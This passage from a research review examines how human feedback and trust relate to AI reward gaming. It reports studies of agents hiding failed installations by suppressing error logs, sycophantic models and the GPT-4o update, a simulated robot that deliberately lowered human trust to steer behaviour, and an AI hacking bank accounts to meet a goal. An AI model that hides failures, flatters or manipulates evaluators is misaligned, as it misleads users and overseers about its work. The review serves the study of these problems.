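When RLHF prefers another policy to the truly best one, that policy looks better but is worse, so its J_obs is higher and its J is lower. This is possible only if E⁺ has risen, E⁻ has fallen, or both. Lang and colleagues call the rise in E⁺ deceptive inflation, because the agent gains approval by making people overestimate its work. They call the fall in E⁻ overjustification, because the agent does worse work to correct an underestimate. They prove that at least one must occur whenever RLHF settles on a policy that is not truly best, provided that the same events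 always look the same to the evaluator.

For example, an agent that installs software while a person reads the log can add a short instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log is empty, the person can't tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never attempted one.

Suppose a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user must also discover it, and skipping the installation is worth 0. An evaluator who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a hidden failure and a 70 percent chance of a skipped installation rates the outcome at −1.8. The agent therefore gets a better rating for hiding a failure than for showing it, although the user is worse off. Showing the failure gets the better rating only when the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6, or about 83 percent. Lang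 and colleagues ran simulations with their own figures, and the agent stopped hiding errors exactly where the theory predicted.

In this example, evaluators' trust affects what the agent learns. The more readily they assume that an empty log means nothing failed, the more the agent gains by hiding failures, so too much trust during training can produce a less trustworthy agent.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another of the paper's examples, a successful installation normally prints no message, but a suspicious evaluator takes this as a sign that the agent skipped the installation. The agent then learns to print long logs that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving they did last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

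Well-calibrated trust would solve the problem in principle. The paper shows that if evaluators knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, their estimates would be right on average and J_obs would equal J. But it calls this assumption unrealistic, and the policy also keeps changing during training.

A more practical approach is to account for the evaluator's limited view during training. In four small tests with simulated evaluators, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the adjusted method found it in three, one of which the researchers attributed to luck. The adjusted method requires the developer to know what people believe when they see a given log. Even then, feedback can't reveal some preferences. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so no rating can show which the user prefers. The researchers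 also suggest combining cheap ratings with some expensive full inspections, or letting evaluators question the agent about what they cannot see. Their analysis does not cover agents that report on their own work, such as coding agents that falsely claim success.

### Does flattery win trust?

Sycophancy, or agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy, is the most familiar way for a model to win approval without being right. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an influential study of its causes by Sharma and colleagues (2024). In human ratings collected by Anthropic, raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. When the researchers optimised answers against models of such preferences, the answers sometimes became less truthful and more agreeable.

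Evaluators may prefer agreement in a single comparison and still distrust an assistant that always agrees. Carro (2024) tested this in *Flattering to Deceive* by asking 100 participants three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT and half used a version instructed to agree with them. Participants gave an initial answer to each question and then a final one. Before the final answer, they had to consult the model on the first question but could choose whether to do so on the other two.

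In the ChatGPT group, 47 of the 50 participants used the model and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 in the sycophantic group. Stated trust rose in the ChatGPT group and fell in the sycophantic group, although by less than one point on each item of a five-point scale.

Carro showed half of each group the correct answer after each question, to find out whether people objected to errors or to the flattery itself. In the sycophantic group, stated trust fell significantly among those who saw the correct answers (p = 0.0016) but not among those who did not (p = 0.26). Carro nevertheless concludes that people distrust sycophancy even when they cannot confirm an error. Of the 16 people who followed the sycophantic model throughout without seeing the answers, 15 said it was unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 of them blamed its tendency to agree. These comments show that people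 noticed the flattery, but the trust ratings fit better with the idea that it reduced trust most once people saw the errors it had led them to make.

The study has other weaknesses. Carro excluded 70 people, or 41 percent of participants, because they did not follow the instructions or the model failed to be sycophantic. She describes the model's agreement as highly exaggerated. Many participants thought it abnormal, and some attributed this to the special version of the model or its instructions, so the results may be weak evidence about milder flattery in an ordinary assistant.

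In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect on trust when people asked for personal advice. They first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done. One test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In a sample of posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time.

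The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict of this kind and read a response that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the community that they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model for eight rounds. Commercial models endorsed users' actions about as often as the sycophantic model did.

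People who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the responses about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The imagined conflicts produced the same pattern. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published a peer-reviewed version in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants. It again found that a single conversation could make people less willing to repair a conflict.

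### Why the experiments disagree

The simplest explanation is that a factual question has an answer that can expose flattery. Carro's participants wanted to know when Napoleon died, so agreement with a wrong guess was useless to them. Most personal conflicts have no such answer, which Cheng and colleagues note makes sycophancy hard to recognise in any single response, even for developers. A model can also flatter users by contradicting them, as when someone writes that they think they did something wrong and the model disagrees.

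The flattery also differed in how obvious it was. People may resent praise when they recognise it as a tactic, but accept the same judgement when it seems to come from an independent reader. In personal matters they also have a motive to accept it, since it supports their view of themselves.

The results also depend on the comparison groups. Carro compared sycophancy with standard ChatGPT, which could presumably answer most of the questions correctly. In the imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues compared it with a response saying that the person was in the wrong, so part of the difference in trust may be a penalty for criticism rather than a reward for flattery. Their experiments do not include a model that declines to take sides, which would help separate the two.

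Trust in a flattering model therefore probably depends on whether people can see that the model is wrong, whether they notice the flattery, and how much they want to believe it. These experiments differ in all three factors at once, so they do not show their relative importance. A direct test would use equally subtle flattery on factual and personal questions and reveal the right answer to some participants. The results do suggest that flattery is most likely to gain trust when users have no good way to check the advice.

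### The GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, shows how the same problem can get past a company's tests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

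The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

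Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

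The trial with users was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings and then counted such ratings as a sign of quality, along with users' preferences and how much they used the model. A model that had learned to please people would do well in that trial. The testers who had doubts were judging the model's behaviour directly, so their judgments were a partly independent source of information.

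This is the company's own early assessment, and it does not give the size of each change's effect, so it is unclear how much the new reward contributed. The case is still important because it involved a widely used product, whereas Wen and colleagues studied small models in a faulty set-up. The feedback also came from users rather than hired evaluators. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people, but they question how much the same happens with feedback from paid annotators. Annotators can be given instructions and time to check an answer, while a user's thumbs-up often means only that they liked it.

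### Robots that plan around trust

A developer might try to prevent manipulation by rewarding an agent for gaining trust. Guo and colleagues studied this idea in a simulated search mission similar to the one described earlier. A robot advised a person whether to put on heavy protective gear at each of 15 sites. Its basic reward depended only on the person's injuries and the time taken, but like the earlier robots, it took the person's trust into account when planning its advice.

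The results depended on how people were assumed to act when they distrust the robot. Under the "disuse" model, people who reject its advice follow their own judgement, while under the "reverse psychology" model they do the opposite of what it recommends. In the second model, a person with trust at 0.2 does the opposite 80 percent of the time, so the robot should advise against wearing the gear if the goal is to get them to wear it. Very low trust therefore makes the robot's advice as effective at influencing people as very high trust does, and the worst level is 0.5, where the advice has no predictable effect.

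The robot therefore learned to lower trust further when it was already low. In the simulation, a failure changed trust twice as much as a success, so destroying trust was also quicker than building it. When trust started at 0.33 and the robot was good at detecting threats, average trust fell to 0.22 by the end of the mission. The manipulation worked by the mission's own measure, as the team's average score was −768, slightly better than the −798 it averaged when trust started at 0.67.

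The manipulation worked only because the robot correctly predicted how the person would behave. When the robot expected reverse psychology but the person ignored advice they distrusted, the team scored −809. When the robot correctly expected this, the team scored −711 and the robot did not manipulate trust. The study cites evidence that people sometimes use reverse psychology on each other, but it is entirely a simulation and does not show that they treat robots this way.

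The proposed correction adds a bonus whenever the robot's advice increases trust:

R_trust(k) = R_mission(k) + λ(k) · [trust rises at site k]

The bracket equals 1 if trust rises and 0 otherwise. The weight λ(k) falls from about 30 at the first site to almost zero at the last, so the robot has a strong incentive to build trust early and can concentrate on the mission later. When the person did use reverse psychology and trust began at 0.33, the bonus raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 but worsened the team's score from −768 to −833. When trust began at 0.67, the bonus hardly changed the score. Even with the bonus, the robot gave misleading advice near the end of a mission, when it had little future trust to gain.

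This bonus is safer than a reward for approval because, in the simulation, trust rises only when the robot's advice matches whether a threat was really there, and the person always finds out. If people saw only part of the outcome, the same bonus could reward the robot for bad advice. The misaligned robot would have received the bonus at every site with the soldier described earlier, who saw the time taken but not the injuries.

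## What experiments with AI teammates show

The tally model described earlier leaves out when a failure happens and how much harm it does. Experiments with AI teammates suggest that both affect trust, and that a team's results can be a poor measure of how much its human member trusts the AI.

Most of these experiments vary an AI partner's accuracy rather than its reward, and none of the partners discussed here was a language-model agent. Any conclusion about reward gaming is therefore an inference. Some of the experiments measure only the trust people report, while others measure what people stake on the AI or how well the team performs.

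### One mistake in fourteen images

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people each watched an AI classifier label 14 images. Some participants played a military operator looking for security risks, and others played a moderator protecting children on social media. The classifier made one mistake, a false alarm about something harmless, except in a control group that saw no mistakes. The researchers varied whether the mistake came first, last or at a random point, and whether it was one that 117 other people had earlier judged severe or mild. At the end, everyone rated their trust from 1 to 5.

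Average trust was 3.03 in the severe conditions and 3.27 in the mild ones. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last. A mild mistake in the same position left trust at 3.35, so a late mistake seems to lower trust substantially only when it is severe.

The tally model cannot produce this pattern. For someone who starts at α = 6 and β = 4, with steps of 1 for a success and 2 for a failure, thirteen successes and one failure in any order lead to a final trust of 19/25, or 0.76. To fit these results, the model would have to give more weight to recent and costly failures. With that change, the cautious robot in the earlier example would also lose less trust for its many trivial mistakes.

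Freel and colleagues split their participants among 16 conditions, with only about 23 people in each, so the evidence is weaker than one would expect from the total sample size. When they left out the people who had seen no mistake, the effects of timing and severity were barely significant (p = 0.047 and 0.043), and their combined effect was not significant (p = 0.08). Trust after a late, severe mistake was 0.85 points lower than after no mistake in the military role, and 0.55 points lower in the social media role. The researchers conclude that such mistakes reduce trust only in the military role, but the overall analysis found no significant effect of context, and the study may have been too small to detect the drop in the social media role.

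If the pattern is real, trust in a gaming agent will depend partly on when people notice the fault. An agent caught at the end of a project would lose more trust than one that errs at the start and then works well for weeks, even if the first agent did less harm overall. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could order a system's outputs so that a good one comes last. Although the experiment did not test this, training might lead to the same behavior if the reward included users' end-of-session ratings, since an agent could earn high ratings by finishing with something easy.

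### Confident mistakes

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet money, whereas Freel and colleagues asked only for opinions. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and the AI's stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the truth. The questions had invented premises, so participants could not know or look up the answers and had to rely on the AI's confidence.

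Normally, the AI was right 70 percent of the time and tended to be more confident when it was right (45 to 85 percent) than when it was wrong (20 to 55 percent). For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong but came with a confidence of 70 to 100 percent. The AI then behaved normally for the last 45 questions.

People who saw these five answers bet 5 cents on average and made correct judgements 78 percent of the time, while a control group bet 7 cents and was correct 89 percent of the time. They went on to win 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents for the control group. Another group saw five right answers given with low confidence. Their bets fell less, but they still won only 4.2 cents per question.

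In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40, and after | Correct judgements up to question 40, and after | Winnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢, 6.8¢ | 92%, 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢, 6.4¢ | 87%, 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢, 5.9¢ | 84%, 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢, 5.3¢ | 86%, 90% | 158¢ |
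| 7 | 5.5¢, 5.5¢ | 80%, 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢, 5.8¢ | 72%, 84% | 118¢ |

A single confident mistake had no clear effect on bets. After five such mistakes, people eventually judged the answers almost as well as the control group did (90 percent correct, compared with 92), but they still bet 1.5 cents less per question. Someone who is right 90 percent of the time gains an average of about 0.8 cents for every cent bet, so this caution cost them roughly 1.2 cents per question. That was most of the gap in winnings between the two groups, so the lasting damage came mainly from reluctance to bet rather than from poorer judgment.

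The bets measure reliance more closely than a trust rating does, because money is at stake. But participants bet on their own judgement of the answer, so someone who was sure that the AI was wrong could also bet 10 cents. A low bet therefore shows that a person is unsure whether the AI is right, which is slightly different from refusing to follow it.

Distrust also spread from one subject to another. When the AI was confidently wrong only about maths or only about trivia, people afterwards bet less on both, though the drop was larger for the affected subject (0.94 cents, compared with 0.53). A user who finds that an agent has faked a test result may likewise start to doubt its summaries and arithmetic, even if they don't have the same fault.

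A gaming agent that presents failed work as a success makes much the same mistake as this AI did in answers 11 to 15. But the experiment differed in two ways. First, Dhuliawala and colleagues revealed the correct answer after every question. Without that, the five wrong answers would have looked like some of the AI's best, and people would have had no reason to bet less. Second, the AI's fault was temporary, so continued caution was undertrust and cost people money. A fault that comes from the reward will probably recur whenever the agent gets the same opportunity, until somebody retrains it, so lasting caution may be well calibrated.

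### Explanations, control and what users learn

Designers often add explanations and settings to a system so that people will trust it. In *"Good Enough" Agents*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, Rodriguez (2023) argues that these features can produce overtrust. Rodriguez bases this argument on two online studies of recommender systems, which varied whether the system explained its recommendations, how much users could adjust it, and how reliable it was.

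In one study, 526 people used a film recommender to choose several films to watch. In the other, 529 people played a game in which three diners split the bill equally and each orders either a cheap hot dog or an expensive lobster. An adviser called the Dining Guru recommended a dish in each round. Participants in both studies took a test before and after using the system. The film test covered facts about films, such as which genre has the highest ratings, and the dining test covered the game's rules and strategy.

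The comparison group had a reliable system with no explanations and little or no control. People given full control learned less than this group in both studies, by 0.53 units on the thesis's scale for films and 0.56 for dining. Explanations reduced learning by 0.46 in the dining game, but the drop of 0.30 in the film study was not statistically significant. These effects are small, at most about half a test question.

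Neither study measured trust. Rodriguez infers overtrust from the loss of learning, reasoning that people who think a system is capable stop thinking for themselves. The thesis also offers an explanation that does not involve trust. A horror fan who keeps adjusting the recommender will see mostly horror films and may conclude that horror is the most highly rated genre. The studies can't separate the two explanations.

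Rodriguez also concludes that a less reliable system can counteract overtrust, but the results are mixed. Lower reliability on its own reduced learning in both studies. Combined with full control, it reduced the loss in the film study (0.35 instead of 0.53) but barely changed it in the dining game (0.51 instead of 0.56). Combined with explanations in the dining game, it increased the loss (0.61 instead of 0.46). Deliberately making a system less reliable does not look like a dependable way to keep its users alert.

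The loss of learning could still make gaming harder to detect, because users need their own knowledge of a subject to notice that an agent has pursued the wrong goal in it. If features that make a system more pleasant to use also leave people knowing slightly less, they could slowly make them worse at noticing gaming, even if trust ratings never change.

### Noisy partners that caught more

In Rodriguez's third experiment, 104 people played a chase game. Each participant controlled one of three predators in a square arena, and two automated partners controlled the others. The prey was faster than any predator, so the three had to work together. One partner, the Chaser, always headed straight for the prey, while the other, the Interceptor, headed for where the prey was going to be. Everyone played 20 recorded rounds of 30 seconds.

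For half the participants, the partners were reliable, and random noise pushed them off their strategies in only about 10 percent of their steps. For the other half, it did so in about 75 percent. The noisy teams did better, averaging 3.87 captures per round compared with 3.50 for the reliable teams. Participants' own captures hardly differed (1.38 and 1.45), and most of the gain came from the Chaser. Rodriguez suggests that the prey could escape a reliable Chaser by circling the edge of the arena, whereas noise made the Chaser cover more ground, somewhat like the Interceptor.

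Participants' stated trust did not follow their team's results. On a 7-point scale, the median rating was 4 for the noisy partners and 4.5 for the reliable ones, not a significant difference (p = 0.09). Participants may not have noticed that the noisy partners were catching more, or the erratic movement may have cancelled out any credit they gave for it. With 52 people in each group, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest drop in trust.

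Here "reliability" means how faithfully a partner carried out its programmed strategy. Heading straight for the prey was a poor proxy for catching it, so the more faithfully the Chaser did this, the fewer captures it made. An agent with a faulty reward can have the same problem, and it may look dependable because it pursues the wrong target consistently. The comparison is limited to this point because the Chaser followed a fixed rule and had no reward to game.

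In an exploratory analysis, participants who trusted their partners more tended to do better when the game froze and they had to place everyone from memory, contrary to the usual worry that trust makes people complacent. Rodriguez suggests that people kept watching because they could hardly catch the prey alone. Rodriguez reports testing 46 statistical models in reaching this result, so it needs confirmation. If it holds, trust may be most likely to reduce monitoring when people hand over a task completely, as users of coding agents often do.

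### A partner trained on the team's score

Hanabi is a cooperative card game that researchers use to test AI partners. Two players try to build five coloured stacks of cards in ascending order. Each can see the other's cards but not their own, and they can communicate only through a limited number of hints about colour or number. The best possible score is 25, and three wrongly played cards end the game.

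An AI can learn Hanabi by playing with copies of itself, with the score as its reward. This encourages private conventions that only the copies understand. In published results, one such agent averaged 24.0 points with copies of itself but only 3.0 with partners it had not trained with. The score among copies was a proxy for being a good partner, and the agent found a way to earn it that worked poorly with other partners. The agent broke no rules, but its designers presumably did not want this.

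*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared Other-Play, a learned agent whose training is meant to prevent such conventions, with SmartBot, which follows rules written by a programmer. Each of 29 people played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. The researchers expected the learned agent to score higher and players to prefer it.

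The scores were not significantly different (p = 0.709), but when participants compared the agents directly at the end, they favoured SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which agent they trusted more. They were divided on the eighth, mental workload. Some found the learned agent undemanding because they had given up trying to cooperate with it. One participant complained that it ignored the information in their hints.

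Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the learned agent, yet all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. They totalled 57, 68 and 70 over three games with the learned agent, and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

The result for trust depends on how the researchers asked about it. Participants also rated the statement "I do not trust the agent" after each game, and those ratings did not differ significantly between the two partners. The direct comparison may have been more sensitive, or participants' general preference may have influenced their answer about trust. In the after-game ratings, experienced players reported less comfort and worse teamwork with the learned agent than novices did.

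Judged by score alone, the players trusted the learned agent too little. But they had other reasonable goals, such as knowing what a hint meant and seeing their partner act on it. The agent's reward left out these goals, so the reward was misspecified from the players' point of view, even though it measured the official score perfectly. Their low trust then came from being unable to understand the agent, and there was no sign that it was gaming the score.

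### What people want from a partner

The 2021 experiment compared only two agents, so it could not show whether people dislike learned partners in general. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) tested eight agents, including one that played at random, in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. Each of the 241 participants played four games with each of two agents. The researchers combined six answers about each agent, covering trust, predictability and mutual understanding, into a teamwork rating.

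A team's score correlated only weakly with this rating, at 0.35 with the random agent included and 0.20 without it. Among the competent agents, the score therefore explained about 4 percent of the variation in the rating. The rating covers more than trust, and neither Hanabi experiment measured reliance separately.

Learned agents trained with off-belief learning were among the most popular partners. This method starts from an agent that acts only on what the game itself reveals, without assuming any conventions. People disliked two other learned agents, including a version of Other-Play, even though these scored best with a wide range of other AI agents. The problem in 2021 was therefore probably the way that particular agent had learned to cooperate, rather than learning from a reward as such.

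People reacted strongly to moves that looked senseless. Participants could press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. Of the presses made after the agent played a card, 43 percent followed a card that the agent should have known was unplayable. Siu and colleagues also estimate that a one-percentage-point increase in how often an agent discards a card known to be playable is associated with a 9-point drop on the 35-point teamwork scale. This estimate extrapolates beyond the data, since none of the competent agents made that mistake in more than about 0.5 percent of their moves when playing with other AIs.

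The researchers propose rewarding agents for avoiding moves that people perceive as irrational, as well as for scoring points. Such a reward would probably make a partner easier to trust, but it is also a proxy, because some good moves look bad. They cite move 37 in AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake at first but later proved pivotal. An agent trained to look sensible might learn to avoid such moves. As an alternative, Siu and colleagues suggest telling people about these moves beforehand and explaining the reasons for them.

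## Whether people read gaming as error or dishonesty

The Hanabi players objected to moves that looked incompetent. Gaming is harder to interpret because the agent is capable but has not done what its user wanted. The user may see this as either a competence violation or an integrity violation.

Whether a user reads gaming as error or dishonesty affects how much they trust the rest of the agent's work. Suppose a coding agent works through 100 tasks and reports trouble with 20 of them, and the user then finds that one of the other 80 does not work. A user who thinks the agent is weak at database code can check the database tasks and the 20 it flagged, but one who thinks it is dishonest has no reason to believe any of the 80 favourable reports. An apology from the agent will not help much, because the user already doubts what it says.

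### Why a single dishonest act weighs so much

*I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) summarises psychological research showing that people give more weight to good news when judging someone's competence and to bad news when judging their integrity. People still think a mathematician who solved a hard problem is great after a slip in addition, but they remember a student for the one exam they cheated on. This is probably because success at something difficult is strong evidence of skill, while honest behaviour is weak evidence of honesty, since dishonest people also behave honestly most of the time.

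Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. A user starts out 90 percent sure that an agent is skilled and 90 percent sure that it is honest. A skilled agent fails one task in 10 and an unskilled one fails four in 10. An honest agent fakes one result in 1,000 and a dishonest one fakes one in 10. Bayes' rule then gives the user's beliefs after one violation, and again after ten tasks without another:

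| The user's belief that the agent is | At the start | After one violation | After ten clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled (the violation is a failure) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Honest (the violation is a fake) | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Ten successes raise belief in the agent's skill above its original level, because an unskilled agent would rarely achieve them. They raise belief in its honesty only a little, because a dishonest agent would produce ten honest results in a row about a third of the time. The tally model described earlier cannot represent this difference, because every failure adds the same amount to β.

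### Skill, disobedience and loopholes

*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, notes that ability and integrity may diverge in such agents. When an agent sends an email, the user has to judge both whether the email is right and whether the agent should have sent it.

Ratings of a robot's competence and honesty can move in opposite directions. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), a robot handed objects to people either directly or with playful tricks. The tricks slightly raised ratings of the robot's competence but lowered ratings of its reliability, ethics, transparency and benevolence. They accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in competence ratings and 36 percent of the variation in transparency ratings. However, people enjoyed the tricks and probably would not enjoy finding a faked test result, so these findings may not apply to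 gaming.

Research on loopholes is more closely related to gaming. Bridgers, Schulz and colleagues (2021) describe exploiting a loophole as doing what someone says but not what they want, and found that adults consider this less bad than refusing outright. *Skirting the Sacred* found the same in neutral situations, but in an experiment with 360 people, participants judged loopholes to be as bad as non-compliance when someone used them to dodge a moral obligation.

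This work is about loopholes used by people, so it may not apply to machines. If it does, some users will see gaming as a sly kind of obedience rather than as error or dishonesty, and their reaction will depend on what the check was meant to protect. They might forgive an agent that got round a formatting rule but be outraged by one that got round a safety test in medical software.

### The same explosion, explained as an error or a choice

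*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) kept the harm constant and varied its explanation. In a computer game, 44 students scouted an area for enemy troops, following a guide that could detect explosives. For half of them the guide was a virtual soldier, and for the rest it was a four-legged robot secretly controlled by an experimenter. Partway through, an explosion a few metres ahead startled the students but did no damage.

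In one mission, the guide then said its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had recommended the quickest route because they were losing time. Each student heard both explanations, in an order the researchers varied, and rated the guide from 1 to 5 at three points in each mission.

| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
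|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Before they heard an explanation, the students mainly doubted the guide's ability. Both explanations partly repaired trust in its ability. The error explanation also restored trust in its benevolence and integrity almost to their starting levels, while the choice explanation left trust in its integrity unchanged and lowered trust in its benevolence further. The pattern was the same for the robot and the soldier, although the researchers had expected people to judge them differently.

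A guide that accepts danger to save time has much the same fault as the misaligned robot that never recommended armour in the search missions. Results from Kox and colleagues suggest that once users learn the reason for such advice, they may come to see the adviser as indifferent to their safety rather than unskilled.

But the two explanations differed in more than the cause they gave, because only the error version included an admission by the guide that it had failed to advise the student correctly. That admission may have worked as an apology. Some students also blamed the sensor rather than the guide. Students liked the guide less after the choice explanation, but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission, so the effect on reliance is uncertain.

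### Apologies and denials after a broken promise

Sebo and colleagues tested the two readings with a robot that broke a promise. Their 82 participants played ten rounds of a shooting game against a small humanoid robot. Before the third round, the robot promised not to use a power-up that freezes the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds, but then used it anyway. The robot exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button for half the participants (the competence version) and celebrated for the others (the integrity version). After the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

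In the next round, the participants had a chance to freeze the robot in return.

| What the robot did | Participants who froze it at the first chance |
|---|---|
| Blamed the wrong button, then apologised | 14% |
| Blamed the wrong button, then denied it | 29% |
| Celebrated, then apologised | 30% |
| Celebrated, then denied it | 60% |

The retaliation did not last. Participants had two more chances to freeze the robot, and the integrity version made no significant difference on either. Before the last chance, the robot had passed up an opportunity to freeze them again, which may have made them less likely to retaliate.

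When trust was rated from 1 to 7 at the end of the game, the robot that blamed the wrong button and then apologised scored 3.54, while the robot that celebrated and then apologised scored 2.88. The robot that celebrated and then denied everything had provoked by far the most retaliation, but its trust score was not significantly lower than any of the others.

An honest admission also made participants more convinced that the robot had lied to them. They rated this 6.5 out of 7 when the robot celebrated and then apologised, compared with 5.05 when it celebrated and then denied it. Earlier research on job applicants, cited by Sebo and colleagues, found that denial worked better than apology after an integrity violation, but backfired if the lie later came out.

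Together with the findings from Kox and colleagues, this suggests a risk in training agents on human approval. If people forgive a failure caused by a weak sensor or a wrong button more readily than a deliberate choice, this training could favour explanations that present gaming as an accident. Neither experiment involved training an agent, so this is only a prediction. But Sebo and colleagues warn that presenting an integrity failure as a competence mistake may mislead people about what a robot can do and what it is likely to do next.

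### Does trust recover?

In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had participants work with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes and followed them with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. The study had 240 participants and the robot made three mistakes, according to Wadley's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes*. By the end, none of these strategies had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises restored its perceived benevolence, but not its perceived ability or integrity, and denials consistently worked worst.

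Surprisingly, perceived integrity did not recover, even though these were ordinary mistakes. Perhaps a robot's apology seems insincere when the robot then makes the same mistake again. If so, repeated errors can look like an integrity violation even without any sign of dishonesty. Gaming, which also tends to recur, could have the same effect.

In *Towards Ethical AI* (Schelble, Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 40 teams of two people and one autonomous teammate each completed three missions. In every mission the teammate did something ethical or unethical and then apologised or denied it. Unethical acts significantly lowered trust in both the teammate and the team, and neither apologies nor denials effectively restored it. The teammate's ethics made no significant difference to the team's score, and unethical teammates had shorter times. Someone who saw only the scores and times would therefore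 have found nothing wrong, as often happens with gaming.

In contrast, a related experiment found that trust in the AI recovered, though perhaps only partly. *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* (Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues, 2023) also used three missions and a team of two people and an AI, with a confederate playing the AI. By the third mission, trust had returned to its level in the first. But the researchers measured trust after each mission, so the first measurement already followed an unethical act and may have been well below where trust would have stood without any violation.

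The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks. A good explanation can mostly repair trust after a single error, at least in the ratings that Kox and colleagues collected, but none of these experiments clearly shows a full recovery after repeated mistakes or unethical acts. The experiments also don't address whether trust should recover. If an agent still has the reward that led it to game, a user whose trust has returned to its old level is overtrusting it.

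### Who gets the blame

In the experiments described so far, the robot or its partner explained the fault. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) instead described events and let people interpret them. In their basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. This is close to gaming, because the AI achieves the stated goal in a way the user presumably did not want.

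Fifty people rated the user and the AI on scales from 0 to 100. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. They also thought the AI had been better able to foresee the outcome (68 compared with 38). Of their explanations, 26 percent mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20 percent autonomy, 18 percent broken norms and only 6 percent capability. People evidently did not read the hacking as incompetence, but it worked in the story, so they had little reason to.

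Another study varied how much the AI decided for itself:

| Who decided what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

People shifted blame to the AI when it chose the means, and blamed it hardly any differently when it also chose the goal, even though the last version of the story described an AI seeking power. A gaming agent usually finds its own way to satisfy a goal that someone else gave it, and this evidence suggests that is enough for people to hold the agent mainly responsible.

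Carro and Lagnado found that people judged an AI less harshly than a human for the same decision. When an AI asked for money and a human decided to hack the banks, the human's blame rating was 94, compared with 74 for the AI when the roles were reversed. *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* reports a similar pattern in people's feelings. Integrity violations reduced positive feelings more when a human committed them, while ability violations had a larger effect when a robot committed them. Kox and colleagues found no such difference, but the soldier and robot in their study were both characters on a screen, which may have made them seem more alike.

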